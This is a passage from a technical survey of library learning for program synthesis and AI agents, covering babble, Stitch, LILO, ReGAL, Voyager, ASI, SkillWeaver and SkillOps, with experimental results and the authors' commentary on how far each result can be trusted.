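Babble starts by applying the equation x + y = y + x and storing the results in an e-graph, a structure that holds many equivalent forms of a program compactly. The e-graph puts 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 in one group, and 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 in another. A larger program that contains 1 + 3 points to the whole group, so babble does not need a separate copy of the larger program for each form of the sum.

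Babble then looks for shared patterns by anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. Given 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, it keeps the symbols that agree and puts a parameter where they differ, which gives x + 1. The pattern x + y would also fit, but it is less specific, and every call would need two arguments.

Finally, babble selects which patterns to keep. By the formula above, x + 1 shortens the total only from the fourth use onward, so babble would reject it if these two expressions were the whole corpus. The choice is harder in a larger corpus. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026), which applies babble to music, points out that many candidates overlap or are alternative ways to capture the same structure, and that each takes space to store. Babble therefore evaluates combinations of functions, keeping only the most promising combinations as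 it works up from small expressions to whole programs. This lets it choose functions that work well together, but without Stitch's guarantee about each individual function. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) also contrasts Stitch's guarantees with babble's use of equations.

In an example from Cao and colleagues, a trivial difference in the code affected how far it could be compressed. Three programs that draw polygons had 208 nodes in total (a node is roughly one symbol). Some of the hexagons came with an instruction to scale them by 1, which has no effect. A method that compares code symbol by symbol could find a function for scaled polygons and reduce the total to 72 nodes. Removing the scale-by-1 instructions shortened the original programs to 196 nodes, but the symbol-by-symbol result grew to 81, because the plain hexagons no longer matched the scaled polygons.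 Given the equation that scaling by 1 changes nothing, babble reduced the shorter programs to 72 nodes.

On the solutions from DreamCoder's runs, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and was 10 to 100 times faster, though slower than Stitch. Cao and colleagues also ran it on the four sets of technical drawings, with and without equations:

| Drawings | Original nodes | Without equations | With equations |
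|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |

The equations made the results 11 to 26% shorter, and no run took more than 134 seconds. Most of the compression came from the shared functions, which babble could largely find without equations.

Someone who knows the area has to write the equations. Cao and colleagues wrote 7 to 17 for each set of drawings. They wrote equations for only two of DreamCoder's five areas, lists and physics, because they understood those best.

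### Stitch on ordinary Python

Both tools work best with small, regular languages in which almost any piece of code can become a parameter. Python has more complicated rules. In *Leroy*, Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024) tested Stitch on a subset of Python. Their tool, also called Leroy, translates programs into Stitch's format, collects the functions Stitch finds, rejects those that would be invalid in Python, and translates the rest back into Python.

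A proposal can fail in several ways. Stitch may propose a function that covers both `x == y` and `x != y` by taking the comparison sign as a parameter, but Python does not accept a call like `compare(x, ==, y)`. It may also propose an incomplete fragment such as `1 +`. Even a valid function can need extra code. If the repeated lines change a variable, the new function has to return the changed value, and each call has to store it.

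Bellur and colleagues ran Leroy on 122 test programs from a university compilers course, averaging seven lines each. Leroy rejected 3,123 incomplete fragments, 32 functions with invalid parameters and about 42,000 below the minimum size of 20 nodes. This left six functions, each used 2.5 times on average. One of them assigned values to two variables and printed their sum.

The compression ratio was 1.04, so the programs themselves became about 4% shorter, but the total including the library grew by 1.2%. Bellur and colleagues attribute this growth to the parameters and return values that Leroy had to add after Stitch had selected the functions. A function that saves space in Stitch's simplified format can therefore stop doing so once it is translated.

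The researchers describe the corpus as a worst case, because the programs are smaller and less repetitive than most production code. They also left out functions that call other extracted functions, which removed one source of compression. A large commercial codebase could give a very different result.

### From shorter proofs to harder problems

The tests so far measured how much shorter programs became, which is only indirect evidence that a library will help solve problems. *Twitch* (Axelrod, Johansson and Smallbone, 2026) tested this more directly in mathematics. Its system runs Stitch on proofs found by Twee, an automatic theorem prover, and then uses the recurring patterns to guide Twee on other problems in the same field.

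One group of problems uses a logic whose only operation, f, means "not both". The pattern f(x, x) then means "not x", and it recurs throughout the proofs. Twee normally tries shorter equations first. Twitch makes Twee count patterns like f(x, x) as shorter than they are, so Twee tries equations with these patterns sooner.

Axelrod and colleagues identified 70 problems that Twee could not solve in 1,000 seconds and that about 90% of other provers also failed to solve. Twee solved 18 of the 70 when given patterns that Twitch had learned from easier proofs. The 70 problems were held out, since Twitch had no proofs of them to learn from. However, the budgets were not equal, because the time limit excluded the time spent learning the patterns, and the researchers tried eight combinations of settings on each problem. Some of the 18 may be due to the extra attempts.

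On problems that Twee could already solve within 300 seconds, the patterns roughly halved its running time when combined with one of its existing search strategies. Without that strategy, the improvement was modest. These speedups are weaker evidence of learning, because Twitch had extracted the patterns partly from proofs of the same problems.

Twitch uses its patterns to guide the prover's search, whereas DreamCoder would add them to the language as new functions. Axelrod and colleagues tested that approach too. On one problem, defining f(x, x) as a function cut the time from about 250 seconds to 10, compared with 130 when the pattern only guided the search. But each definition also creates new steps for Twee to consider, and raising the number of definitions from one to ten caused many more searches to run out of time. The same trade-off between breadth and depth arose in DreamCoder.

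Using more past proofs did not always help. Twee solved one additional problem only when Axelrod and colleagues limited the source proofs to those from problems with very similar axioms.

### Past programs and future tasks

Compression measures how useful a function would have been for existing programs, but a library is meant to help with future ones. The difference matters most when a system learns from one task at a time. After the first two programs in the `fn0` example, adding the function makes the code one symbol longer overall, so a rule based on past programs rejects it, while a system that expected the third program would keep it.

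Hernandez Cano and colleagues call these two approaches retrospective and prospective compression. They score a set of library functions H on a set of programs P as follows:

utility(H, P) = Σ size(h) × uses(h, P), over all functions h in H

A retrospective learner chooses the functions with the highest utility for the programs written so far. A prospective learner also takes future programs into account:

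retrospective: H = argmax utility(H, past programs)

prospective: H = argmax E[utility(H, past and future programs)]

E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability given the tasks so far. Unlike the rule in Stitch, this score does not subtract the length of the library, so the learner needs a separate limit on how many functions to save.

To find out which approach describes people better, Hernandez Cano and colleagues used a puzzle called the Pattern Builder Task, in which participants reproduced black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They combined basic shapes, such as a line, a square and a triangle, using operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later puzzles, so each person built up a small library.

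The first experiment had 14 puzzles, most of which built on an earlier finished pattern. Saving each solution was therefore a good strategy. The second had 16 puzzles in groups of four, and each group shared a hidden component. If h is that component and x is a basic shape, the four patterns were:

- h plus x
- h minus x
- the overlap of h and x
- the inverse of h, plus x

Hernandez Cano and colleagues chose the patterns so that no finished pattern was a shortcut to another in its group. The best thing to save was h.

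A retrospective learner discovers this late. Suppose h has size 4 and the first two patterns each have size 6. After one puzzle, every part has been used once, so the finished pattern scores 6 and h scores 4. After the second puzzle, h has been used twice and scores 8, more than either pattern, but half of the group's puzzles are already solved. Someone who has learned from earlier groups how the puzzles fit together could save h after the first puzzle.

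Each experiment had 30 participants. Hernandez Cano and colleagues report excluding four from the first and five from the second for disengagement, which left 26 and 25. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the first experiment too, since the puzzles, success rate and average age are the same, but it reports 30 participants after exclusions.

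Participants solved 92.4% of the puzzles in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. They took an average of 3.9 and 4.5 steps per puzzle, while solutions without helpers would have taken 8.6 and 9.6. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of steps using a helper rose from 21% in the first puzzle to 87% in the last.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues gave the same puzzles to six computer models:

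| Model | What it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | Nothing | Ran out of computation at puzzle 7 in the first experiment and 9 in the second |
| Greedy | Each finished pattern | Completed the first experiment, failed from puzzle 9 in the second |
| Random | A random selection of intermediate steps | Failed the last four puzzles of the first experiment |
| Retrospective compression | The parts that best compress past solutions | Completed both |
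| GPT-5.2 | Functions it chooses to write | Completed both |
| GPT-5.2 with a record of earlier puzzles | Functions it chooses to write | Completed both |

They compared the helpers chosen by people with those chosen by the three models that completed both experiments. They took the helpers that participants saved most often and calculated how well these compressed the solutions to the entire sequence, including later puzzles. In the first experiment, people and retrospective compression both came close to the best choice possible with hindsight, while GPT-5.2 chose less useful helpers than people did. In the second, people again came close, but retrospective compression and both versions of GPT-5.2 did consistently worse.

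Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people save what they expect to need. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not build a model that predicts future puzzles, so they could not test it directly. They also pooled the participants' choices and kept the most common ones, which removes individual mistakes and may produce a better library than a typical participant had. GPT-5.2 ran with low reasoning effort, so its results are weak evidence of what stronger models would save.

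Choosing functions by how well they compress past programs can give poor results when tasks follow a changing pattern. In Stitch's held-out test, by contrast, the old and new programs came from the same source, and functions that compressed one set compressed the other almost as well.

A system that learns one task at a time can reduce the problem by keeping its old solutions and revising its library as new ones arrive. Bowers and colleagues note that Stitch is fast enough to run extraction much more often than before. In the second experiment, a system revising its library this way could replace a finished pattern with h as soon as the second puzzle in a group revealed it.

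To save h after the first puzzle, the system would have to predict which tasks come next. Hernandez Cano and colleagues suggest learning the library together with a model of how the tasks change. If the model's predictions were wrong, the system would fill its library with functions that are not useful for later tasks.

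## LILO: adding language models and documentation to compression

Stitch labels the functions it finds with numbers, such as `fn_42`, instead of descriptive names. This doesn't affect a conventional search, which only runs the code, but language models rely heavily on names to work out what code does. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that puts Stitch into a learning cycle like DreamCoder's and adds a language model, which helps solve the tasks and then names and documents the functions Stitch extracts.

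### Learning from task descriptions

DreamCoder learned from examples alone. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) introduced LAPS, which also learned from short descriptions of the training tasks, such as "large six gon" for a hexagon. LAPS learned which words tend to go with which functions and used these links to guide both the search and the choice of library functions. If the solved tasks contain many polygons with sides of length 3, compression may produce a polygon function with that length built in. But words like "large" and "small" in the descriptions suggest that the length should be a parameter.

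LAPS solved an average of 82.0% of held-out drawing tasks, compared with 42.6% for DreamCoder with the same search budget. Even without descriptions at test time, a plain search solved 62.2% of the tasks with the best LAPS library and 41.4% with DreamCoder's.

LAPS had to learn the links between words and code from a few hundred tasks. LILO instead uses language models that have already learned such links from large amounts of text and code.

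### One round of LILO

One of LILO's domains is string editing. Each task has a description, such as "if there is consonant replace that with p", and about 30 example words with their edited versions.

LILO first prompts Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with the available functions, some solved tasks and a description of the new task. Codex writes up to 16 programs per task, and LILO keeps those that give the right output for every example. LILO then looks for more solutions using a search guided by a neural network, as in DreamCoder. Codex can already identify vowels, whereas a search would have to find them among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations of letters.

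Next, Stitch looks for code that the solutions share. Here are two of the functions it found, simplified and translated into Python:

```python
fn_42 = either("a", either("e", either("i", either("o", "u"))))

def fn_43(text, new, old):
    return "".join(new if matches(old, c) else c for c in text)
```

LILO then sends each function to GPT-3.5 with up to ten examples of its use, and asks for a name and a description. Grand and colleagues call this step AutoDoc. It works through the functions in order, so once `fn_42` has a name, that name appears in the examples for `fn_43`. The documented versions look like this:

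```python
# Matches any vowel.
vowel_regex = either("a", either("e", either("i", either("o", "u"))))

# Replaces every match of a pattern in a text.
def replace_substr(text, new, old):
    return "".join(new if matches(old, c) else c for c in text)
```

The code has not changed, but a model can now see what it is for. The consonant task takes one call:

```python
replace_substr(text, "p", anything_but(vowel_regex))
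```

In the next round, Codex receives the documented library and the solved tasks rewritten with it. LILO rebuilds the whole library in every round, so it can discard functions that only seemed useful at first. The final string library had several layers of functions built on other functions. For example, `replace_consonant_with_substring` calls `vowel_regex` and two other learned functions.

### Results with and without a library

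Grand and colleagues tested LILO on the three domains from LAPS: 500 string-editing tasks, 103 questions about scenes of simple objects, and 111 drawings. All the systems in this table had access to task descriptions. Each figure is the percentage of held-out tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| System | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamCoder-style search with a library | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
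| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO did best in all three domains, but most of its advantage over DreamCoder on strings came from the language model. The fairest way to isolate the library's effect is to compare LILO with the baseline that combines the language model and search without learning a library. Grand and colleagues estimate that the two cost nearly the same per round of search on the drawing tasks, about $4.10 for LILO and $4.20 for the baseline. The language model alone cost about half as much.

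On average, LILO solved two more string tasks out of 500 than the matched baseline, less than one more scene task, and 12 more drawings out of 111. The drawing result depends heavily on one run, which solved 73.9% of the drawings. The other two runs averaged 36.5%, slightly below the baseline's mean.

A second experiment strengthens the evidence for LILO's advantage on drawings. Grand and colleagues replaced the automatically generated descriptions with human-written ones, which were much less regular. One person described a drawing as "boomerang". LILO solved 30.0% of the drawings, while the matched baseline solved 16.8%. LILO stays ahead even without its best run. On strings and scenes, the two systems were again within two percentage points of each other.

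The baseline without a library also learns from experience, since its prompts include tasks it has already solved. The results therefore show how extracted functions compare with stored solutions, and the functions clearly helped only on the drawing tasks. LILO also did worse on drawing than the older LAPS, although Grand and colleagues could not reproduce the DreamCoder score that Wong and colleagues reported for the same tasks.

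### Correct functions that the model could not use

Grand and colleagues also ran LILO without the conventional search, so that only the language model wrote programs. This allowed them to measure how Stitch's functions affected the model, with and without documentation:

| What the language model received | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Undocumented functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
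| Documented functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |

The undocumented library made the model perform worse in every domain, including by 23 points on strings. Grand and colleagues read the model's programs and concluded that it had trouble using unnamed functions in the right places. The examples in its prompt had also become harder to follow because Stitch had rewritten them with names like `fn_42`.

Documentation recovered 10 of the 23 points lost on strings and most of the small loss on scenes. But the model still did no better with the documented library than with no library. LILO led overall only when it also used conventional search. Grand and colleagues did not run this full system without documentation, so how much documentation contributed to its results is unknown.

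Documentation didn't help with drawing, perhaps because some of it was wrong. One function draws a polygon with sides of length 2. GPT-3.5 named it `double_length_loop_move_rotate` and wrote that the length doubles on each pass, but it stays the same. GPT-3.5 also gave identical descriptions to two snowflake functions, one that draws small shapes as arms and one that draws medium shapes.

A further test shows that the functions themselves were useful. Grand and colleagues switched off learning, froze each final library and gave it to a search that had no access to task descriptions. This search could not benefit from function names or documentation, so any improvement came from the code. For systems that did not build a library, they created one afterwards by running Stitch on the solutions.

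| Library given to the search | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting operations only | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| From DreamCoder-style search | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| Extracted afterwards from language model and search | 55.7 | 89.0 | 27.6 |
| From LILO without search or documentation | 50.7 | 93.9 | 30.6 |
| From full LILO | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

The fourth row shows results for the undocumented library that had hurt the language model. With this library, the search's score more than doubled on strings and rose from 0.9% to 30.6% on drawing. The same functions could therefore help one solver and hinder another. A compression score can't predict this, because it depends on the code's length, not on whether a model can tell what the code does.

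### ReGAL: refactoring with a language model

Grand and colleagues also tried replacing Stitch with GPT-4. Only 19% of the functions it proposed were valid code, and they barely shortened the solutions, whereas Stitch's shortened them by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. But the test used a specialised language based on lambda calculus, which is much rarer than Python in models' training text.

ReGAL (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) has a language model refactor ordinary Python instead. It starts with correct programs for up to about 200 tasks, so, unlike LILO, it doesn't have to solve the training tasks itself. It groups similar tasks and begins with those that have the shortest descriptions. For each group, GPT-3.5 writes helper functions and rewrites every program to use them.

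Stitch replaces code with an equivalent call, so its rewriting preserves what a program does. A language model can easily change a program's behaviour by mistake, so ReGAL runs each new version and accepts it only if its result matches the original's. Otherwise, ReGAL gives GPT-3.5 feedback on what went wrong and prompts it to try again.

ReGAL also revises its library from time to time. For example, a triangle function with a small size built in fails on tasks that need medium triangles. ReGAL gives GPT-3.5 the function's successes and failures, and GPT-3.5 can add a size parameter. If a function still fails too often, ReGAL removes it.

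Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the finished libraries on held-out tasks with five language models. The tasks involved drawing, working out dates, crafting objects in a text version of Minecraft, algebra, and questions about tables. The baseline used the same original programs as examples but had no helper functions. These are the percentages solved by two of the models:

| Tasks | CodeLlama-13B, baseline | CodeLlama-13B, ReGAL | GPT-3.5, baseline | GPT-3.5, ReGAL |
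|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawing | 45.6 | 57.1 | 36.9 | 49.3 |
| Dates | 42.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Crafting | 18.8 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Algebra | 14.0 | 17.6 | 43.2 | 55.4 |
| Tables | 29.1 | 27.9 | 87.4 | 89.2 |

Accuracy rose in 21 of the 25 comparisons across the five models. Part of CodeLlama's gain could come from using a library written by a different model, but GPT-3.5 also improved with a library it had written itself. CodeLlama-13B directly reused the most common functions, calling them repeatedly in its test programs. But it rarely used any of them unless the prompt first told it to think about which ones might be relevant.

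The comparison only partly matched the two agents' budgets. Both saw ten example programs, but ReGAL's prompts also contained up to 20 functions, and the comparison did not count the work of building the library.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested ReGAL without the steps that act on failed checks, but not without any checking. Without retries, CodeLlama-13B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 51.9% on dates, from 55.0% to 48.3% on drawing, and from 34.1% to 30.4% on crafting. Removing the editing step lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points, and keeping functions that ReGAL would have deleted lowered it by 3 to 12. These figures come from development tasks, which the researchers also used to choose ReGAL's settings.

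Checking functions also helped when the tasks changed. The baseline solved 7.8% of crafting tasks with unfamiliar objects, and ReGAL solved 11.4% with its existing library. Deleting functions that did badly on 20 new examples, without adding any, raised this to 14.9%.

Checking the code doesn't guarantee that a model will use a function properly. In 13 drawing tasks, CodeLlama-13B succeeded without the library but failed with it. Seven of these failures came from mistakes in the code around the functions, and four from calling the wrong function or one that didn't exist.

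Some of ReGAL's functions would do poorly on a compression test because they save little code. For date questions, ReGAL tended to wrap single operations in functions such as `get_date_one_year_ago`, whose names match the wording of the questions. CodeLlama-13B improved more on dates than on any other task, which again suggests that when a language model uses a function, a clear name can matter as much as the amount of code the function saves.

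ReGAL's drawing scores are higher than LILO's, but the scores are not directly comparable because ReGAL started with correct programs, worked in Python and used different models.

### Evidence from newer models

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far better at programming. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat LILO or ReGAL with stronger models. Such a test might find a smaller benefit, because a model that can easily write the whole program has less need for a library.

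Names still mattered to somewhat newer models. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed the meaningful names from Python classes and asked models to summarise what the code was for. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept misleading but plausible names when it rewrote deliberately obscured code.

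Some recent evidence also supports keeping a symbolic component. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared GPT-5 with specialised search tools in four areas of program synthesis. The tools solved about as many problems or more, and were faster, though GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem. This comparison covers finding programs, not extracting functions from them. The closest evidence on extraction is GPT-5.2's relatively poor choice of helpers in the pattern puzzles of Hernandez Cano and colleagues.

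*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most similar recent system, is for agents that use websites. A language model writes a skill only when several similar successes support it, and the skill must then work on another example. The system periodically merges, rewrites and deletes skills, accepting a change only if it reduces the total description length without lowering success on a separate set of tasks. On websites from three fields it had not trained on, it completed 43.5% of tasks, compared with 26.3% for the next best method. It also trained the underlying model on its own successes, so the library accounts for only part of that score.

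## Voyager and web agents: storing each success as a callable skill

LILO and ReGAL build functions from code that several solutions share. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach. Its agent plays Minecraft by writing programs, and it saves each program that completes a task as a new skill. Later agents that use websites adopted the same design but tested each skill more strictly.

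### Voyager's loop

Minecraft has no set goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, and better tools give access to better materials, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Voyager acts in the game by writing JavaScript that calls ready-made commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item. It repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. Its prompt lists the agent's surroundings, health and inventory, and the tasks it has completed or failed so far.
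2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five stored skills that look most relevant.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages, along with feedback such as "I need 2 more planks", and revises the code.
4. A separate GPT-4 prompt checks whether the agent has completed the task and suggests a correction if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
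5. If the check succeeds, Voyager stores the program. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

When Voyager gets a new task, GPT-3.5 first drafts general advice on how to do it. Voyager adds the latest feedback from the game, converts the combined text into an embedding too, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. The new program can call these skills or adapt their code, so skills can build on one another, as DreamCoder's functions did.

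Voyager doesn't compare its programs before storing them. GPT-4 is prompted to write generic, reusable functions, but it works on only one task at a time. After crafting a shovel, a pickaxe and an axe from stone, Voyager could have three programs with nearly the same steps. A compression method would look for one function to replace all three, with the tool as a parameter.

This resembles the "Memorize" baselines in the DreamCoder experiments, which stored every solution whole. Voyager has an advantage over them because GPT-4 can adapt a stored program that doesn't quite fit. GPT-4 also reads only five skills at a time, so a large library doesn't lengthen its prompt.

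### Voyager with and without its library

Wang, Xie and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing or revising code. They gave the agent up to 160 iterations to reach each level of tools, and ran each version three times:

| First tool made of | Iterations with library | Iterations without library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wood | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
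| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | Never reached |

The library made little difference at first, when it held little to reuse, but without it the agent tended to stop discovering new items in the later stages. The agent also depended on other parts of the system. It discovered 93% fewer items when random tasks replaced those GPT-4 proposed, and 73% fewer without the check for success.

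A second test gave the agent an empty inventory, a new world and four new tasks, with up to 50 iterations for each. Wang, Xie and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, an agent that splits a goal into smaller ones. The table shows the average number of iterations and how many of three attempts succeeded:

| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
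|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3/3) | 30 (3/3) | 30 (1/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
| Compass | 18 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) | 30 (2/3) |

This is the paper's best evidence that the library helps with later tasks, since the two versions of Voyager differed only in whether they had it. The library mostly saved time, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with the library, so the skills were of some use to a different agent. It still did far worse than Voyager did without the library.

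Iteration counts leave out some of the computation the library requires, because it makes prompts longer and Voyager makes extra model calls to describe and retrieve skills. The figures for the new world also leave out the work of building the library. The library saved about 11 iterations per task there, so if it took 160 iterations to build, the length of the exploration runs, it would need about 15 such tasks to save as many iterations as it took to build.

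Voyager's scores are now of historical interest because it used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and other agents of the time could barely play Minecraft. SEAR later tested inherited code libraries with robot agents in more tightly controlled experiments.

### Agent Skill Induction: testing a skill before storing it

Voyager checks whether the agent completed the task, but the check is sometimes wrong. For example, it didn't count an agent's spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. It also doesn't test whether the program would work a second time.

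In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) added such a test. Their web agent, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), starts with basic actions such as clicking and typing. In one example, a user asks how many of a shop's reviews mention the word "satisfied". The agent opens the marketing menu, clicks the list of reviews, searches for the word and reports the answer, 2.

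A language model then judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. If it judges that it did, a model turns parts of the trajectory into functions of two to five actions each. In simplified form:

```python
def open_marketing_reviews():
    click("Marketing")
    click("All Reviews")

def search_reviews(box, button, term):
    fill(box, term)
    click(button)
```

ASI rewrites the trajectory to call these functions and runs it again on the website. It leaves out the last action, which reports the answer 2, because otherwise the run would give the right answer even if both functions were broken. The agent then has to finish the task from the page the functions reach.

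ASI stores the new functions that this run called if the run meets three conditions:

- The model judges that the run completed the task.
- The run called at least one new function.
- Every call to a function changed the page.

Only 15.6% of ASI's attempts to add skills passed testing. Agent Workflow Memory, a similar agent that stores skills as written instructions and doesn't test them, added new skills 31.4% of the time.

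The test repeats the task the function came from, so it shows that the function works on that task but not that it would work on others. For example, `search_reviews` accepts any search term, but `open_marketing_reviews` is useful only on websites with those two links.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared the agents on WebArena's 812 tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each:

| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
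|---|---:|---:|
| No skills | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| Skills as text (Agent Workflow Memory) | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| Skills as code (ASI) | 40.4 | 5.0 |

ASI solved 7.7 percentage points more tasks than the agent without skills and 4.1 points more than the agent with text skills. The paper's abstract reports these gains as relative increases of 23.5% and 11.3%. ASI also took 11% fewer steps than the agent without skills and 15% fewer than the one with text skills, but a function call counts as one step even if it performs five clicks. Zhang recommends also reporting the resources used by the actions inside such calls.

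Another experiment on the shopping website separated the effect of testing skills from the effect of making them callable. The agent solved 32.6% of tasks with untested text skills, 39.0% with tested skills rewritten as text, and 40.1% with tested skills it could call as functions. Testing therefore seems to have mattered more than the code format. The main results list a higher score for untested text skills on this website, 34.8%, but even from that baseline, testing would add 4.2 points and callable code another 1.1.

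Code skills had a larger advantage on long, repetitive tasks. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote a set of these, such as adding five products to a shopping cart, and scored each agent by the share of subgoals it achieved. Across five websites, the average score was 80.2% with code skills, 59.5% with text skills and 41.3% without skills. To change a billing and a shipping address, the agent needed 4 steps with code skills and 27 with text skills. Without skills, it used all 50 of its allowed steps and did not finish.

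None of these comparisons used a matched budget. The step counts leave out the steps spent on testing and the model calls that judged attempts and wrote functions. In the web-agent comparison by Hajimiri and colleagues, where ASI was the code-skill method, a plain agent with more steps had higher average success. They repeated the comparison with higher limits, 15 steps for ASI and 20 for the plain agent, using Qwen 3.6-27B on three WebArena websites. The plain agent solved 48.6% of tasks using about 106,000 tokens per task, while ASI solved 47.4% using about 146,000.

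ASI's original gain may therefore not have been worth the extra computation, at least with newer models. The compute-matched audit by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raises the same doubt about similar systems.

### SkillWeaver: practising before the real tasks

ASI learns from the tasks users give it. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) instead has an agent explore each website in advance and set its own exercises. GPT-4o looks at a page and proposes a short skill that is not yet in the library, such as identifying a pill from its colour and markings. The agent tries it, and a language model judges whether it succeeded. If it did, GPT-4o turns the trajectory into a Python function.

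SkillWeaver then tests the function by running it. If the function needs inputs, a model makes up examples. GPT-4o uses the errors to correct the code. The function's documentation includes a log of past uses and problems that agents can read. As the library grows, new functions begin to call older ones.

After 160 rounds of exploration and testing per website, Zheng and colleagues tested the finished library on WebArena. They also gave the skills written by GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

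| Model | Without skills (%) | With GPT-4o's skills (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 14.1 |

The weaker model improved on all five websites. It gained fewer percentage points than GPT-4o, 4.9 compared with 7.2, but its relative gain was larger. Even with the skills, it solved fewer tasks than GPT-4o did without them. This shows that skills from a stronger model can help a weaker one, but not that a weak model could build a useful library for itself.

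Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 57 tasks on four live websites, where the skills raised its success rate from 40.2% to 56.2%. On the website about cars, the rate stayed at 11.1%. With the skills, the agent reached the right final page in four of the nine car tasks but then failed at the last steps, which required close reading of the page.

The agents had the same limit of 10 steps per task with and without skills. The 160 rounds of practice on each website did not count toward this limit, so the comparison shows the benefit of a finished library but not whether building it was worth the computation.

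### What goes wrong as the library grows

Agents that save each success separately tend to accumulate duplicates. One task may produce `search_product` and another `find_item`, with nearly the same code. Because an agent retrieves only a few skills at a time, duplicates leave less room for other skills. If it retrieves five skills and four are versions of product search, it sees only one other skill.

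A stored function can also stop working when a website changes its layout. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved ASI from WebArena's simulated shop to the website of the retailer Target. ASI's search function still worked, but its sorting function selected an option from a drop-down menu, while Target's website opens a sidebar. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and avoided the function. Li points out that changes in tasks, tools, underlying models and safety rules can also make a library outdated.

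The third problem is retrieving or choosing the wrong skill. Similar descriptions show that two tasks are about the same subject, but not that the same actions will work. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, tested what happens when a retrieved skill looks relevant but the task needs a different tool. They measured the model's preference just before it chose a tool:

wrong-tool margin = highest score of a similar but wrong tool − highest score of the correct tool or of using no tool

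The scores are the model's raw scores for the first token of each option, and a positive margin means the wrong tool scored higher. The margin was 7.31 without any skills and rose to 10.71 with two skills distilled from past successes. The model was already choosing the wrong tool in these cases, and the skills strengthened that preference.

Lin and colleagues then added notes to each skill on when it applies, what counts as a warning, what to avoid and how to recover from errors. With two of these skills, the margin fell to 2.26, so the model still preferred the wrong tool, but much less strongly.

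They also tested Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve several apps. It solved 62.5% of the tasks without skills, 66.1% with ordinary skills and 76.2% with the annotated ones. Ordinary skills therefore helped overall, despite the harm in some cases. On a second benchmark, the notes made almost no difference: the score was 46.8% with ordinary skills and 46.9% with annotated ones.

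An agent can also fail after choosing the right function. In one SkillWeaver test, the agent had to find a recipe for chocolate chip cookies without nuts. It picked a suitable search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results.

### SkillOps: repairing the library between tasks

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, treat these problems like the maintenance of ordinary software. SkillOps takes a library, repairs it and returns it in a form that other agents can use without changes to their own code. It describes each skill by five properties, illustrated here with a product search:

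- when the skill can run (the shop's page is open)
- what it does (it types a product name and presses Enter)
- what it produces (a list of products)
- how to check the result (the list is not empty)
- how it is known to fail (the search box has moved)

SkillOps also records relations between skills, such as whether two are duplicates, or whether the output of one fits the input of another. From this information and a log of past use, it calculates a health score for a library S:

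health = (1/|S|) · Σ w · [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)], over all skills in S

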